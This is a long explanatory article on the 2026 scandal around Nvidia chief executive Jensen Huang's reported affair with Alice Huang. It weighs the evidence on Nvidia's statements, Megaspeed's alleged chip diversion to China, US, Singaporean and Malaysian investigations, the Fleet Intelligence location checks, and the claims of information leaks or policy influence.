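That position lasted about ten days. After the reports of a romance, Jensen Huang emailed all of Nvidia's employees on Sunday 8 November. "I was unfaithful to my wife," he wrote, adding that there was no excuse for what he had done. The Ringer's *I Spy With My Little AI* (2026) includes the message and notes that he turned to the national security concerns only five paragraphs later. ABC News' *Alleged espionage scandal and affair rocks Jensen Huang's world* (2026) quotes him telling his colleagues, "You deserve better from me." The New Indian Express' *An alleged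 affair with Chinese spy?* (2026) reported the apology and the board's decision, announced the same day, to open an inquiry.

The directors were also more cautious than the company had been in late October, when it expressed confidence. They said they had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised, but that their inquiry would examine all available information, according to Ma.

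The email left Alice Huang's name out of the admission, and its wording fitted one affair as well as several. Reports of other affairs followed within days, and he resigned on 12 November.

He next gave a public account on 1 December, in a five-page opening statement for the House interview. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, CNBC's reporters considered it his first acknowledgement of a relationship with Alice Huang. He still did not expressly call the relationship an affair. He wrote of "my interactions with Alice Huang" when he denied having thought she was a spy, and elsewhere apologised for "my affairs", now in the plural. He told the House members about the affair behind closed doors that day.

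Daniel Reyes kept both phrases in his written testimony for the Senate hearing on 3 December. He mentioned the "interactions" in a passage about intelligence and the "affairs" in a passage about his personal life, without connecting them. When senators asked about the connection, he admitted that he had kept the affair from his board. The House transcript came out the next day. Throughout the controversy, his prepared statements were vaguer than his answers under questioning.

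### Which answers were incomplete and which were wrong

| Statement | Later information | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, late October: his interactions with Alice Huang were "not unusual or unexpected" | He testified that he had had an affair with her | Contradicted |
| Nvidia, late October: meeting customers is part of a chief executive's job | The relationship went beyond business | True in general, misleading about her |
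| Jensen Huang, 29 October: dealings with Megaspeed were "normal and not unusual" | He had had an affair with its former chief executive | Seriously incomplete; whether the sales themselves were normal is a separate question |
| Jensen Huang, 8 November: he had been unfaithful | He later spoke of "affairs", and testified to one with Alice Huang | True but incomplete |
| Jensen Huang, written statements of 1 and 3 December: he had "interactions" with Alice Huang | He described an affair in the House interview on 1 December | True but evasive; his answers to questions filled the gap |

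Some critics call this lying. A section of Mowshowitz's commentary is headed "Jensen Huang Lied About the Affair" and quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who accused Huang of lying to both the board and journalists. Huang has admitted that he did not tell the directors, which is concealment but not necessarily a false statement. The accusation that he lied to journalists is easier to understand, because on 29 October he knew about the affair and still described his company's dealings with the business she had run as "normal".

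The spokesman may not have known of any affair. Companies often send out what their chief executive tells them, and if Jensen Huang was having an affair and hid it from the directors, he may well have hidden it from the press office too. But if the general counsel gave his advice before 29 October, at least one senior executive already thought contact with Alice Huang unwise when Nvidia described it to reporters as nothing unusual. He could have given that advice without knowing of any affair, because the investigations of Megaspeed were reason enough to avoid her.

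Jensen Huang had been working with the crisis communications firm Heller since at least October 2025, a year before his admission, two sources told WIRED. The firm's founder, Risa Heller, is known for helping powerful men through accusations of sexual misconduct and other personal controversies. Heer places the hiring after The New York Times's article about Megaspeed that month. That article would have been reason enough to hire a publicist, and the firm also does ordinary corporate work, so the hiring does not show that he was preparing for questions about an affair. But the contract makes it less likely that he had no advice on what to say when the reports came out a year later.

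What Nvidia's people knew in October could also matter in court. Mowshowitz notes that the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine asked whether the affair was securities fraud, and that Nvidia's shares did roughly 7 per cent worse than the Nasdaq index on the news. US securities law does not generally punish a company for staying silent, but it can punish a statement that misleads investors by leaving out something important, if the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The fall in the share price suggests that investors thought the matter important. A shareholder who sued over the words "not unusual or unexpected" would still have to show that someone responsible for that statement knew about the affair or recklessly failed to ask.

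## Megaspeed and whether Nvidia chips reached China

Nvidia Blackwell chips, which require a US licence to send to China, appear to have reached a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. There is no public proof that Megaspeed sent them. Megaspeed did rent computing power in Southeast Asia to Alibaba, which let the Chinese company use restricted chips without bringing them into China. Some coverage uses "smuggling" for both shipping chips to China and renting out access to them abroad, although US law treats the two very differently.

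### One server, three uses

Suppose a Malaysian company buys a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips and installs it near Kuala Lumpur, where a local bank uses it to detect card fraud. This is an ordinary export, because the server is where the buyer said it would be and the declared customer is using it.

Now suppose the company rents the same server to Alibaba, whose engineers in China log in over the internet, an arrangement called offshore rental. US export rules mainly control goods, software and technical knowledge that cross a border. In this case the chips stay in Malaysia, and Alibaba receives only the results of its calculations.

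In the third case, known as diversion, the company ships the server to Shanghai without telling the seller. US rules still apply to a controlled chip after its first sale, so even a Malaysian company needs an American licence to send it on to China.

| Use of the server | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in Malaysia for a local bank | No licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent company | Licence needed, unless the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
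| Rented from Malaysia to Alibaba | No general licence requirement for rental; some cases disputed | Licence also needed if the exporter knows that the data centre supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies |
| Shipped on to Shanghai | Illegal without a licence | Illegal without a licence |

A single server with eight H200s would be far too small to trigger the new rental control, which is aimed at operators of Megaspeed's size. The eight chips have a combined score of about 126,000, roughly 1 per cent of the 12 million that Morrison Foerster gives as the threshold.

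The law on earlier rentals is unsettled. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer would train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not seem to cover ordinary commercial rentals. The bureau has since taken a broader, contested view of what was already illegal.

Even the first case would have been illegal without a licence if the Malaysian company had a Chinese parent. That test is harder to apply when a Chinese citizen controls a Singapore company through a British Virgin Islands holding company than when the company is a subsidiary of Alibaba. Megaspeed's history includes such an offshore arrangement.

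Rental also gives Chinese companies less reason to pay a smuggler, since they can use the best chips remotely. But they could lose that access if Washington stopped tolerating it. The Chinese AI developer Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing access abroad, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A company using chips in Shanghai avoids that risk, and some customers may also be unwilling to send sensitive data abroad.

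### From a gaming subsidiary to a major Nvidia customer

Megaspeed began as a subsidiary of the games developer 7Road. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says instead that Alice Huang founded it. Both accounts could be true if 7Road registered the company and she built the business. According to Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), CNN described Megaspeed as growing from an inactive subsidiary into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips within three years.

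Free Malaysia Today reports that Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed had no track record when it was approved, so Nvidia may have relied on what it knew of the people behind the company, who had already run cloud and data-centre businesses in China.

On paper, Megaspeed passed to Tan Yong Pong's company in late 2023, but Reuters identified Alice Huang as Megaspeed's later controlling shareholder. US investigators have been examining both its ownership and the alleged smuggling, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*. If they conclude that Megaspeed was an arm of a Chinese company, they could argue that its purchases needed licences from the start, regardless of where the chips are now.

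Megaspeed bought its first chips in 2024, around the time of the Taipei evening. TechSpot reports that the purchases surprised many people in the industry because the company had no visible record in the field. It put the chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, partly in rented space, and leased computing capacity to Alibaba. It was also building its own large data centre at Kota Tinggi in southern Malaysia. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) includes a photograph of construction under way there on 22 October 2026.

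AFP reporters found Megaspeed's Singapore office locked with nobody inside, and neighbours said they had seen no one come or go for months. The registered address of Megaspeed (Thailand) was a two-desk room in a Bangkok coworking space, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). This is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a data-centre company needs few people in a city office and Megaspeed was in the middle of an international scandal when the reporters visited in November 2026.

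### How much it bought, and the $2 billion accusation

The New York Times has put one Megaspeed affiliate's equipment purchases at $4.8 billion or more, according to *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (EconoTimes, 2026). Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Blackwell-generation GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 alone, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The price works out at roughly $45,000 per chip, and the chips would fill about 244 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

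Accounts of the smuggling accusation often cite a smaller figure, $2 billion. It matches The New York Times's estimate of what Megaspeed bought from Nvidia in the year after the Taipei evening, and some or all of those chips may be where Megaspeed declared them. The newspaper reported that US officials were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers evade the controls, but this suspicion does not establish that $2 billion worth of chips went to China.

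The government has been more cautious still in its public documents. It based the seven Entity List additions on a "significant risk" that the companies are, or will become, involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department did not say that a diversion had taken place, or identify any chips or sites.

### The investigations in three countries

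The American inquiry is the oldest. The Department of Justice (2026) described it in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened the case in 2024 after finding suspicious activity while monitoring chip shipments. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in the criminal investigation.

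*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes the suspicious activity as a sign that Megaspeed may have routed restricted chips to Chinese buyers. The two departments themselves wrote only of "potential export control violations" and of criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

The departments published their statement eight days after a New York Times report on Megaspeed. According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Times reported that Commerce halted its work on Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate information, and they described a handover to prosecutors instead of a halt. They did not mention the lawyer. Commerce could have both handed the matter to prosecutors and halted its own work, and the departments did not say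 how much work the prosecutors did between June 2025 and the scandal.

According to the same statement, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The departments did not present Megaspeed as one of those cases.

When Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, it also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Reuters identified as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Bot Mutiny reports that Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to protect its reputation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia's chips, because they come from Taiwan and the rule lacked a footnote that the bureau had used in earlier listings to cover foreign-made products. The bureau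 rejected this reading, and a Commerce official said that existing rules already gave it authority over advanced chips made abroad.

Singapore's inquiry concerned a different offence. Singapore is not bound to enforce American export rules, but it can act against someone who deceives a supplier about where goods are going. Its authorities confirmed an investigation into Megaspeed over corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers, and its Ministry of Home Affairs said that it had not investigated Alice Huang over alleged ties to China, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The "stern warning" she received is therefore little evidence for or against espionage. It is more relevant to diversion, because many diversions begin with a false declaration to a supplier, although a buyer can also lie about other things.

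Malaysia has investigated Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local subsidiary, for possible diversion of AI chips. On the day of the blacklisting, Malaysia advised data centres to cut their links with the listed companies. Most of Megaspeed's known hardware went to Malaysia, so Malaysian investigators may be best placed to find out whether it is still there.

### Megaspeed's denial and Nvidia's count

Since December 2025, Megaspeed has relied on a statement it issued after an earlier Bloomberg investigation. In it, the company accused Bloomberg of "misleading information and incorrect insinuations" and threatened to sue. It also said that the Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and confirmed there was no evidence of illicit transfers.

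None of the three has published a report to that effect, and the American inspection led to a criminal investigation. Finding no violation on a particular day also does not establish that no chips left before then. Megaspeed became more careful after the scandal broke. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with the export rules. A full list of serial numbers and locations would be much stronger evidence than the earlier denial, particularly if outsiders could check it.

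Nvidia has also defended its customer Megaspeed. In mid-November 2025, it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. It later called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked".

Nvidia did not know how many chips to look for. Bloomberg found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through server makers, its count was 50,000 too low. For comparison, $4.8 billion would buy about 107,000 chips at November 2025 prices.

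In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses where the missing hardware was stored, but did not say how many chips it found there. Nvidia had told Washington that it visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

Given the shortfall, the first all-clear cannot have covered everything Megaspeed owned. But the 50,000 chips did not necessarily go to China. Nvidia may have had poor records of its partners' sales and later found the hardware in storage.

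An inspector can count the expected number of chips even when some are missing. Suppose an operator should have 1,000 chips but has sold 200 of them. An inspector counts 600 at one site on Monday. The operator then moves 200 of those to a second site, which already holds 200, and the inspector counts 400 there on Thursday, for a total of 1,000. Comparing serial numbers from the two visits would show that 200 chips were counted twice. Serial numbers matter most for checks that depend on warehouses, because crated hardware is easier to move than a rack connected to power and cooling.

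Nvidia has also given differing accounts of when and why it cut Megaspeed off. A spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that Nvidia had banned all sales and shipments in June 2025, except for spare parts that Commerce later allowed, and that date matches the joint statement. But in mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. In about August 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of the bad publicity around Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call.

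The first two accounts are compatible, because Nvidia could have imposed the ban voluntarily while the government required nothing. The publicity explanation fits the timing less well, since the New York Times published its first big article on her four months after the ban, while Commerce requested sales records one month before it.

The GB300 shipment is harder to explain, because those chips arrived five months after the ban. They may have come from a server maker that had bought them from Nvidia earlier, or from one that did not consider itself bound by Nvidia's list. The ban failed to keep Nvidia's newest chips from Megaspeed. According to Stanciuc, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026.

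### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, four days after the blacklisting, Bloomberg, drawing on loan documents, reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed.

Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from Shanghai Innovation Bank, with its hardware as collateral. To identify the collateral, the bank's November filings to Chinese regulators included the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips. *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, whose parent is in Tokyo, described a server with GB200 chips, also from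 the Blackwell generation, when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency in Shanghai.

These documents are good evidence because the borrowers and lenders drew them up for business reasons, with no American audience in mind, and a valid serial number is hard to invent. Two companies, dealing with different lenders about a year apart, also described the same generation of restricted hardware at the same site.

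Still, a loan filing records what a borrower told a lender. A dishonest borrower could copy the serial number of a rack in another country and pledge equipment it does not have. The bank had a reason to check, but Bloomberg relied on documents and did not report that anyone had seen the rack.

The loan is also oddly large. At the price in the Malaysian import records, 72 chips cost about $3.2 million, less than a quarter of what Shuoyao borrowed. The collateral may have included several racks or other equipment, or scarcity may have pushed up the value of Blackwell chips in China. A smuggled rack would presumably sell for more there than an imported one would in Malaysia, but a premium of more than 300 per cent seems high.

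If the rack is in Shanghai, somebody almost certainly broke US law to get it there, because Trump had excluded Blackwell from the sales he allowed. The filings do not establish who did it. Gigabyte sells to many customers, and the rack could have passed through several owners. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Shuoyao called its links with Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", which denies anything improper but confirms that the two companies did business. TechSpot adds that Alice Huang knows Gigabyte's leaders, which is unremarkable for a large buyer of Nvidia servers. The obvious place to begin would be Gigabyte's sales records, which should identify the rack's first buyer.

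One rack holds 72 chips, or 0.4 per cent of the GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025. Its presence in Shanghai would prove that a route existed, but not that many chips had taken it.

Faisal calls the discovery the first hard evidence that Nvidia's most powerful chips reached China despite the controls. The Business Times makes the narrower, safer claim that nobody had previously revealed Blackwell processors at a Chinese data centre tied to Alice Huang and Megaspeed.

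### What Jensen Huang has said about smuggling

For years Jensen Huang dismissed the idea that Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally. In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips and that Nvidia's systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, but it comes apart into 18 trays, each with four Blackwell chips, and a smuggler can ship the trays separately like ordinary servers. Also in May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, although Huang may not have known about the request when he spoke.

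Huang was just as confident about Megaspeed on 29 October 2026. "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," he said, according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*, adding that he thought the US government had done the same. Bloomberg reported the 50,000-chip shortfall less than two weeks later. Huang could have been referring to a later and more complete count, but Nvidia has not published one.

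By December, Huang was talking about his beliefs instead of the facts. In his House statement on 1 December, he wrote that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge", as Stanciuc reports. According to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026), his testimony that day had none of his earlier certainty. Two days later, in his written statement to the Senate, he used the past tense: "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He acknowledged the recent reports and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating.

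At the Senate hearing, Huang said that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled. This contradicts what he said in May 2025, but it adds little to what prosecutors had already alleged in their six smuggling cases, and he conceded nothing about Megaspeed. By saying "computers", he also placed the companies that assemble the machines between Nvidia and any smuggler.

His written assurance to the senators was also narrow. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them or would divert them. This could be true even if a customer diverted thousands of chips, as long as Nvidia did not believe it at the time. Whether that is enough depends on what the law counts as knowledge, which became a central issue in Congress.

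### What Fleet Intelligence can detect

Jensen Huang told the senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. He also wrote that he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone.

The software appears to come from a monitoring service that Nvidia announced in December 2025. Customers could choose to install a small program on their servers that would report their chips' condition and configuration to Nvidia. Reuters reported at the time that the system could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

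The method relies on the speed of light, which in optical fibre is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose an Nvidia computer in Singapore sends a random number to a chip, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that no other machine can answer in its place. If the signed reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 500 kilometres. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

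A slow reply is less informative. A reply that takes 50 milliseconds may come from a chip in Shanghai or from one in Malaysia on a congested network. Because an operator can always add delay but cannot remove it, the method can prove that a chip is near a given place but not that it has left. Nvidia would have to treat repeated slow replies as a reason to send an inspector.

The larger weakness is that the software works only if the chip responds. Hardware in a crate or a warehouse is switched off, and a smuggler can leave the program uninstalled or keep the server offline. As long as installation is voluntary, Nvidia cannot easily distinguish a smuggled chip from one whose owner declined the service. Detection would not disable the chip either, since Nvidia has publicly opposed building remote off-switches into its products. The software therefore works best for honest operators who want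 to prove where their chips are.

It would not help with offshore rental. If Alibaba's engineers took over the Malaysian server from the local bank, the chip would still respond from the same building within the same few milliseconds. To find out who was using it, the US government would need the operator's customer records.

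## Whether information was passed or policy influenced

No public evidence shows that Alice Huang obtained secrets from Jensen Huang or changed what he asked of the US government. The concern about secrets is stronger than the concern about policy, because he has testified about devices that she may have been able to access. He was arguing for chip sales to China before he says he met her, which weakens the concern about policy.

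The Ministry of State Security would have valued both information and influence over policy, and an operation could gain one without the other. Peter Mattis, a former CIA analyst, told The New York Times that the ministry cares about the technical details of what companies are building and about "shaping decision-making", as TechSpot reports.

### What Nvidia's chief executive knows

Jensen Huang would be a poor source for a chip's detailed design. A Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, and hearing the chief executive talk about them would reveal little of what the design files contain. Nvidia also announces the names and rough launch dates of its chips years ahead.

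Huang knows much that Nvidia does not announce. He would hear early if a new chip ran too hot or a memory supplier fell behind. He knows how many chips TSMC will make for Nvidia and which customers will receive them, so he can estimate how much computing power each big American AI developer will have a year ahead. He also dealt directly with President Donald Trump over the terms for selling chips to China. Chinese officials were deciding at the time whether to allow imports of those chips, and would have liked to know what else Washington might approve.

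Information is classified if a government official has determined that releasing it would damage national security, and passing it to someone without clearance can be a crime. Confidential business information belongs to the company, which protects it through contracts and trade-secret law. Some technical data also falls under export controls, so explaining it to a Chinese citizen can require a licence even though it is not classified. Much of what a spy service wants has no legal protection.

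Suppose that over dinner a chief executive describes a flaw in a warhead that his company's supercomputer helped find, names the customer that will get the first 100,000 units of his next chip, and says the president seems ready for a deal. The flaw is classified, and the customer's place in the queue is confidential. The remark about the president may be neither, but a Chinese trade negotiator might value it more than the customer's name.

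Jensen Huang may have had classified information that he could pass on. *That Security Clearance Jensen Huang Wasn't Sure He Had* (McKay, 2026) cites CNN's report that he received a Q clearance in 2019. This is the Energy Department's clearance for nuclear weapons secrets and is roughly equivalent to Top Secret. CNN's sources said that Los Alamos National Laboratory, which simulates weapons tests on Nvidia hardware, had granted the clearance and that it was no longer active. Huang told senators that he had needed a clearance to enter certain national laboratories.

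A Q clearance makes a person eligible to see classified nuclear weapons information, but he can see a particular file only if he needs it for his work. Nobody has publicly alleged that Alice Huang learned anything about nuclear weapons, or established that Jensen Huang knew anything of value to tell her.

### His denial, and the devices in China

Jensen Huang told the Senate under oath on 3 December, "I never provided sensitive or confidential information to her." His statement to the House two days earlier was more tentative. According to Stanciuc's summary, he said he did not believe he had given her sensitive data.

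Nvidia's own denial is much narrower. Its spokesman John Rizzo said the company does not share classified information with customers. That is probably true but has little bearing on the allegation, since most of what a chip company wants to keep secret is confidential rather than classified. Rizzo was also describing company practice, which does not cover what a chief executive says in private.

Even the broader denial covers only what Jensen Huang knowingly gave away, not anything Alice Huang may have overheard, read on a screen or copied. It also depends on what he considered sensitive. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said he had not been aware that Chinese intelligence was interested in his technology. Someone who does not expect spies may see no harm in mentioning next year's supply.

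The most serious claim about information comes from the same summary, which the committee's Republican majority published on the evening of the interview. It states that Alice Huang had "unmonitored access" at least once in China to devices that held nonpublic Nvidia business information, including Jensen Huang's smartphone and a PC. Three days later the majority published the transcript with an index in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The index states only that she "could have had access" to his devices. This softer wording is probably safer, because the index gives page and line numbers that readers can check.

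Someone left alone with a device may still be unable to get into it. Modern phones and most company laptops encrypt what they store, and a thief who copies an encrypted disk gets nothing readable without the key. But someone close to the owner might have watched him type his passcode, or found the laptop open and photographed the screen. With more time and a spy service's help, she could install software that sends out his messages later. None of this requires the owner to provide anything, so he could honestly deny having done so.

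The ministry might not have needed her to obtain company information from Jensen Huang. In the Xu Yanjun case, its officers copied visiting engineers' computers from hotel rooms, and they could have tried the same with the devices full of company information that Huang took into China.

If Nvidia still has the devices, examining them could show whether anyone used them or installed spyware. Jensen Huang testified that he routinely deletes his messages, so an examination might recover less of what he wrote. But deleted messages may survive on the recipient's phone, and the US surveillance of Alice Huang may have captured them, so the government may hold a better record of the correspondence than he does. He told the House that the correspondence was "sporadic" and ran from late 2023 until a few months before the interview.

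The best proof of a leak would be a report from Alice Huang to the ministry containing non-public Nvidia information that she could have learned only from Jensen Huang. Spyware installed on his laptop while she was with him would be almost as strong. A clean laptop and a complete set of intercepts with no Nvidia secrets in them would make a serious leak unlikely but could not rule one out, because a conversation leaves no trace on a computer and surveillance misses things.

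A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the Senate hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This is some evidence that Huang committed no crime, but it reveals little about whether China learned anything, because information can be taken from someone who has broken no law.

### The argument that she influenced policy

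The case for influence is that Alice Huang affected Jensen Huang's lobbying, and through it US policy. According to this argument, she wanted Nvidia to sell its chips to China, or the ministry wanted it and used her. Jensen Huang listened to her and lobbied for sales to China, and the government allowed some.

The weakest premise is that she wanted such sales. It comes from officials' accounts of her task, including the memo that circulated in spring 2026, and these accounts mention influence only as a possible aim. Nobody has published a message of her raising the subject with Jensen Huang. Rizzo told The New York Times that customers do not ask Nvidia to press Washington on its China policy, but he could hardly know what a customer said to Huang in private.

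Her business interests partly conflicted with the ministry's aims. If Washington had let Alibaba buy Blackwell chips, Alibaba would have had less need to rent them from Megaspeed. Her associates, though, had data centres in Shanghai that could have used the chips, so she might have gained overall. But anyone who assumes that she wanted what the ministry wanted is already assuming that she worked for it.

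Huang's lobbying is not in dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that he met Trump and, separately, Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2025, amid a growing campaign over chip sales to China. CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025) records that he also spoke publicly at a Washington research institute that day. Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) reports that by 11 December Trump had announced he would allow H200 sales.

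Jensen Huang kept up the contacts in 2026. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Elizabeth Warren listed a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, a trip to meet President Xi Jinping and a dinner with Republican senators. The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) adds that his answers to the House showed a close relationship with the White House. If somebody did influence Huang, he was in a position to influence US politicians in turn.

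None of this shows that she caused the lobbying. If she had, his position should have changed after he met her, or at least gone beyond what Nvidia's interests explain.

### What the dates show

Jensen Huang testified that he met Alice Huang in late 2023 and that their sexual relationship began in 2024 and continued through 2025, according to *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). McKay reports that he said it ended in "early 2026". In both accounts, the affair overlapped with her reported contacts with a ministry officer, which began in spring 2025. If these reports are correct, the ministry had an opportunity to use the affair.

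| Date | Jensen Huang and Alice Huang | Nvidia and sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | No reported contact | Nvidia offers China the A800, a version of its A100 chip slowed to satisfy the new rules |
| May 2023 | They have not met, by his account | He tells the Financial Times that the controls tie Nvidia's hands and that China will build its own chips if it cannot buy American ones |
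| Late 2023 | They meet | Washington restricts the slowed chips, and Nvidia prepares the H20 |
| 2024 | The affair begins | Nvidia sells the H20 in China |
| April to August 2025 | The affair continues; a ministry officer is reportedly in touch with her | Washington requires a licence for the H20; he calls the controls a failure and wins licences |
| December 2025 | The affair is at or near its end | He meets Trump and senators, and Trump agrees to H200 sales |
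| October 2026 | They are no longer in contact, by his account | He calls the opportunity in China "large and growing" |
| December 2026 | He has admitted the affair | He says that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America |

The May 2023 interview is the most important entry because Huang was already making his main argument, that a ban on American chips would help Chinese competitors, about half a year before he says they first met. If they met earlier than he says, the interview would be weaker evidence, but Nvidia had designed a chip specifically for China in 2022, before Megaspeed existed.

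Jensen Huang did lobby harder in 2025, during the alleged affair. Culper reported a dinner with Alice Huang in May 2025, the month he called the export controls a failure, and someone who believes the influence theory could fairly point to this. But Nvidia had a more obvious reason to be angry that month, because the new licence requirement for the H20 had just forced it to write off $4.5 billion. Lobbying was also more likely to succeed because the new president was willing to bargain over chips.

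Jensen Huang now asks to sell more powerful chips abroad than he did in 2023, but his request has not clearly grown relative to the best chip of the day. In 2023 Nvidia was selling China slowed versions of its newest products. By December 2026 Blackwell was no longer the newest generation, and Huang told senators that American companies should be free to sell older generations abroad if the government permits it.

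Huang's support for selling to China did not weaken after the alleged relationship ended. Open Magazine's *Jensen Huang's China push under scrutiny* describes an October 2026 interview with Fortune in which he was still promoting the Chinese market. He also defended Blackwell sales when speaking to House members who were investigating him as a possible target of Chinese intelligence. If he had only been repeating her opinions, he would have had every reason to drop them by then. He may have been permanently persuaded or too proud to retreat, but the simpler explanation is that the opinions were his own.

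### What he would have argued for anyway

Nvidia has a large financial interest in selling to China. In late 2023 it said that China and a few other restricted destinations had been providing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China alone provided a fifth today, and other sales stayed the same, it would bring in about $26 billion a quarter, more than ten times Nvidia's latest licensed sales there. The true gain would be smaller while chips are scarce, because some of those sent to China would otherwise go to customers elsewhere, but it would still be large enough to explain years of lobbying.

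Other companies with the same interest behaved similarly. AMD accepted the 15 per cent arrangement in August 2025 for its own Chinese chip. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a nearly $10.5 million effort at the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Sources told CBS that Teter spoke to government officials several times a day. Nvidia and its industry organised this campaign, which did not depend on Huang's private life.

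Warren, one of Jensen Huang's harshest critics, also attributes his conduct to money. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records her telling the hearing that he had spent years "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security. If she is right about his motive, the lobbying can be explained without Alice Huang.

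The dates do not rule out a subtler kind of influence. A spy service may prefer a target who already agrees with it, because encouraging someone is easier than changing their mind and harder to detect. Alice Huang could have made Jensen Huang more confident in his views, or told him which arguments would be well received in Beijing.

She also had a direct interest in the Diffusion Rule, because Megaspeed needed chips in Malaysia and the rule would have capped how many most companies there could buy. Nvidia attacked the rule immediately in January 2025, after the affair had begun, so the timing is consistent with her having influenced its position. But Nvidia had its own interest in opposing the rule, and Oracle and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it too.

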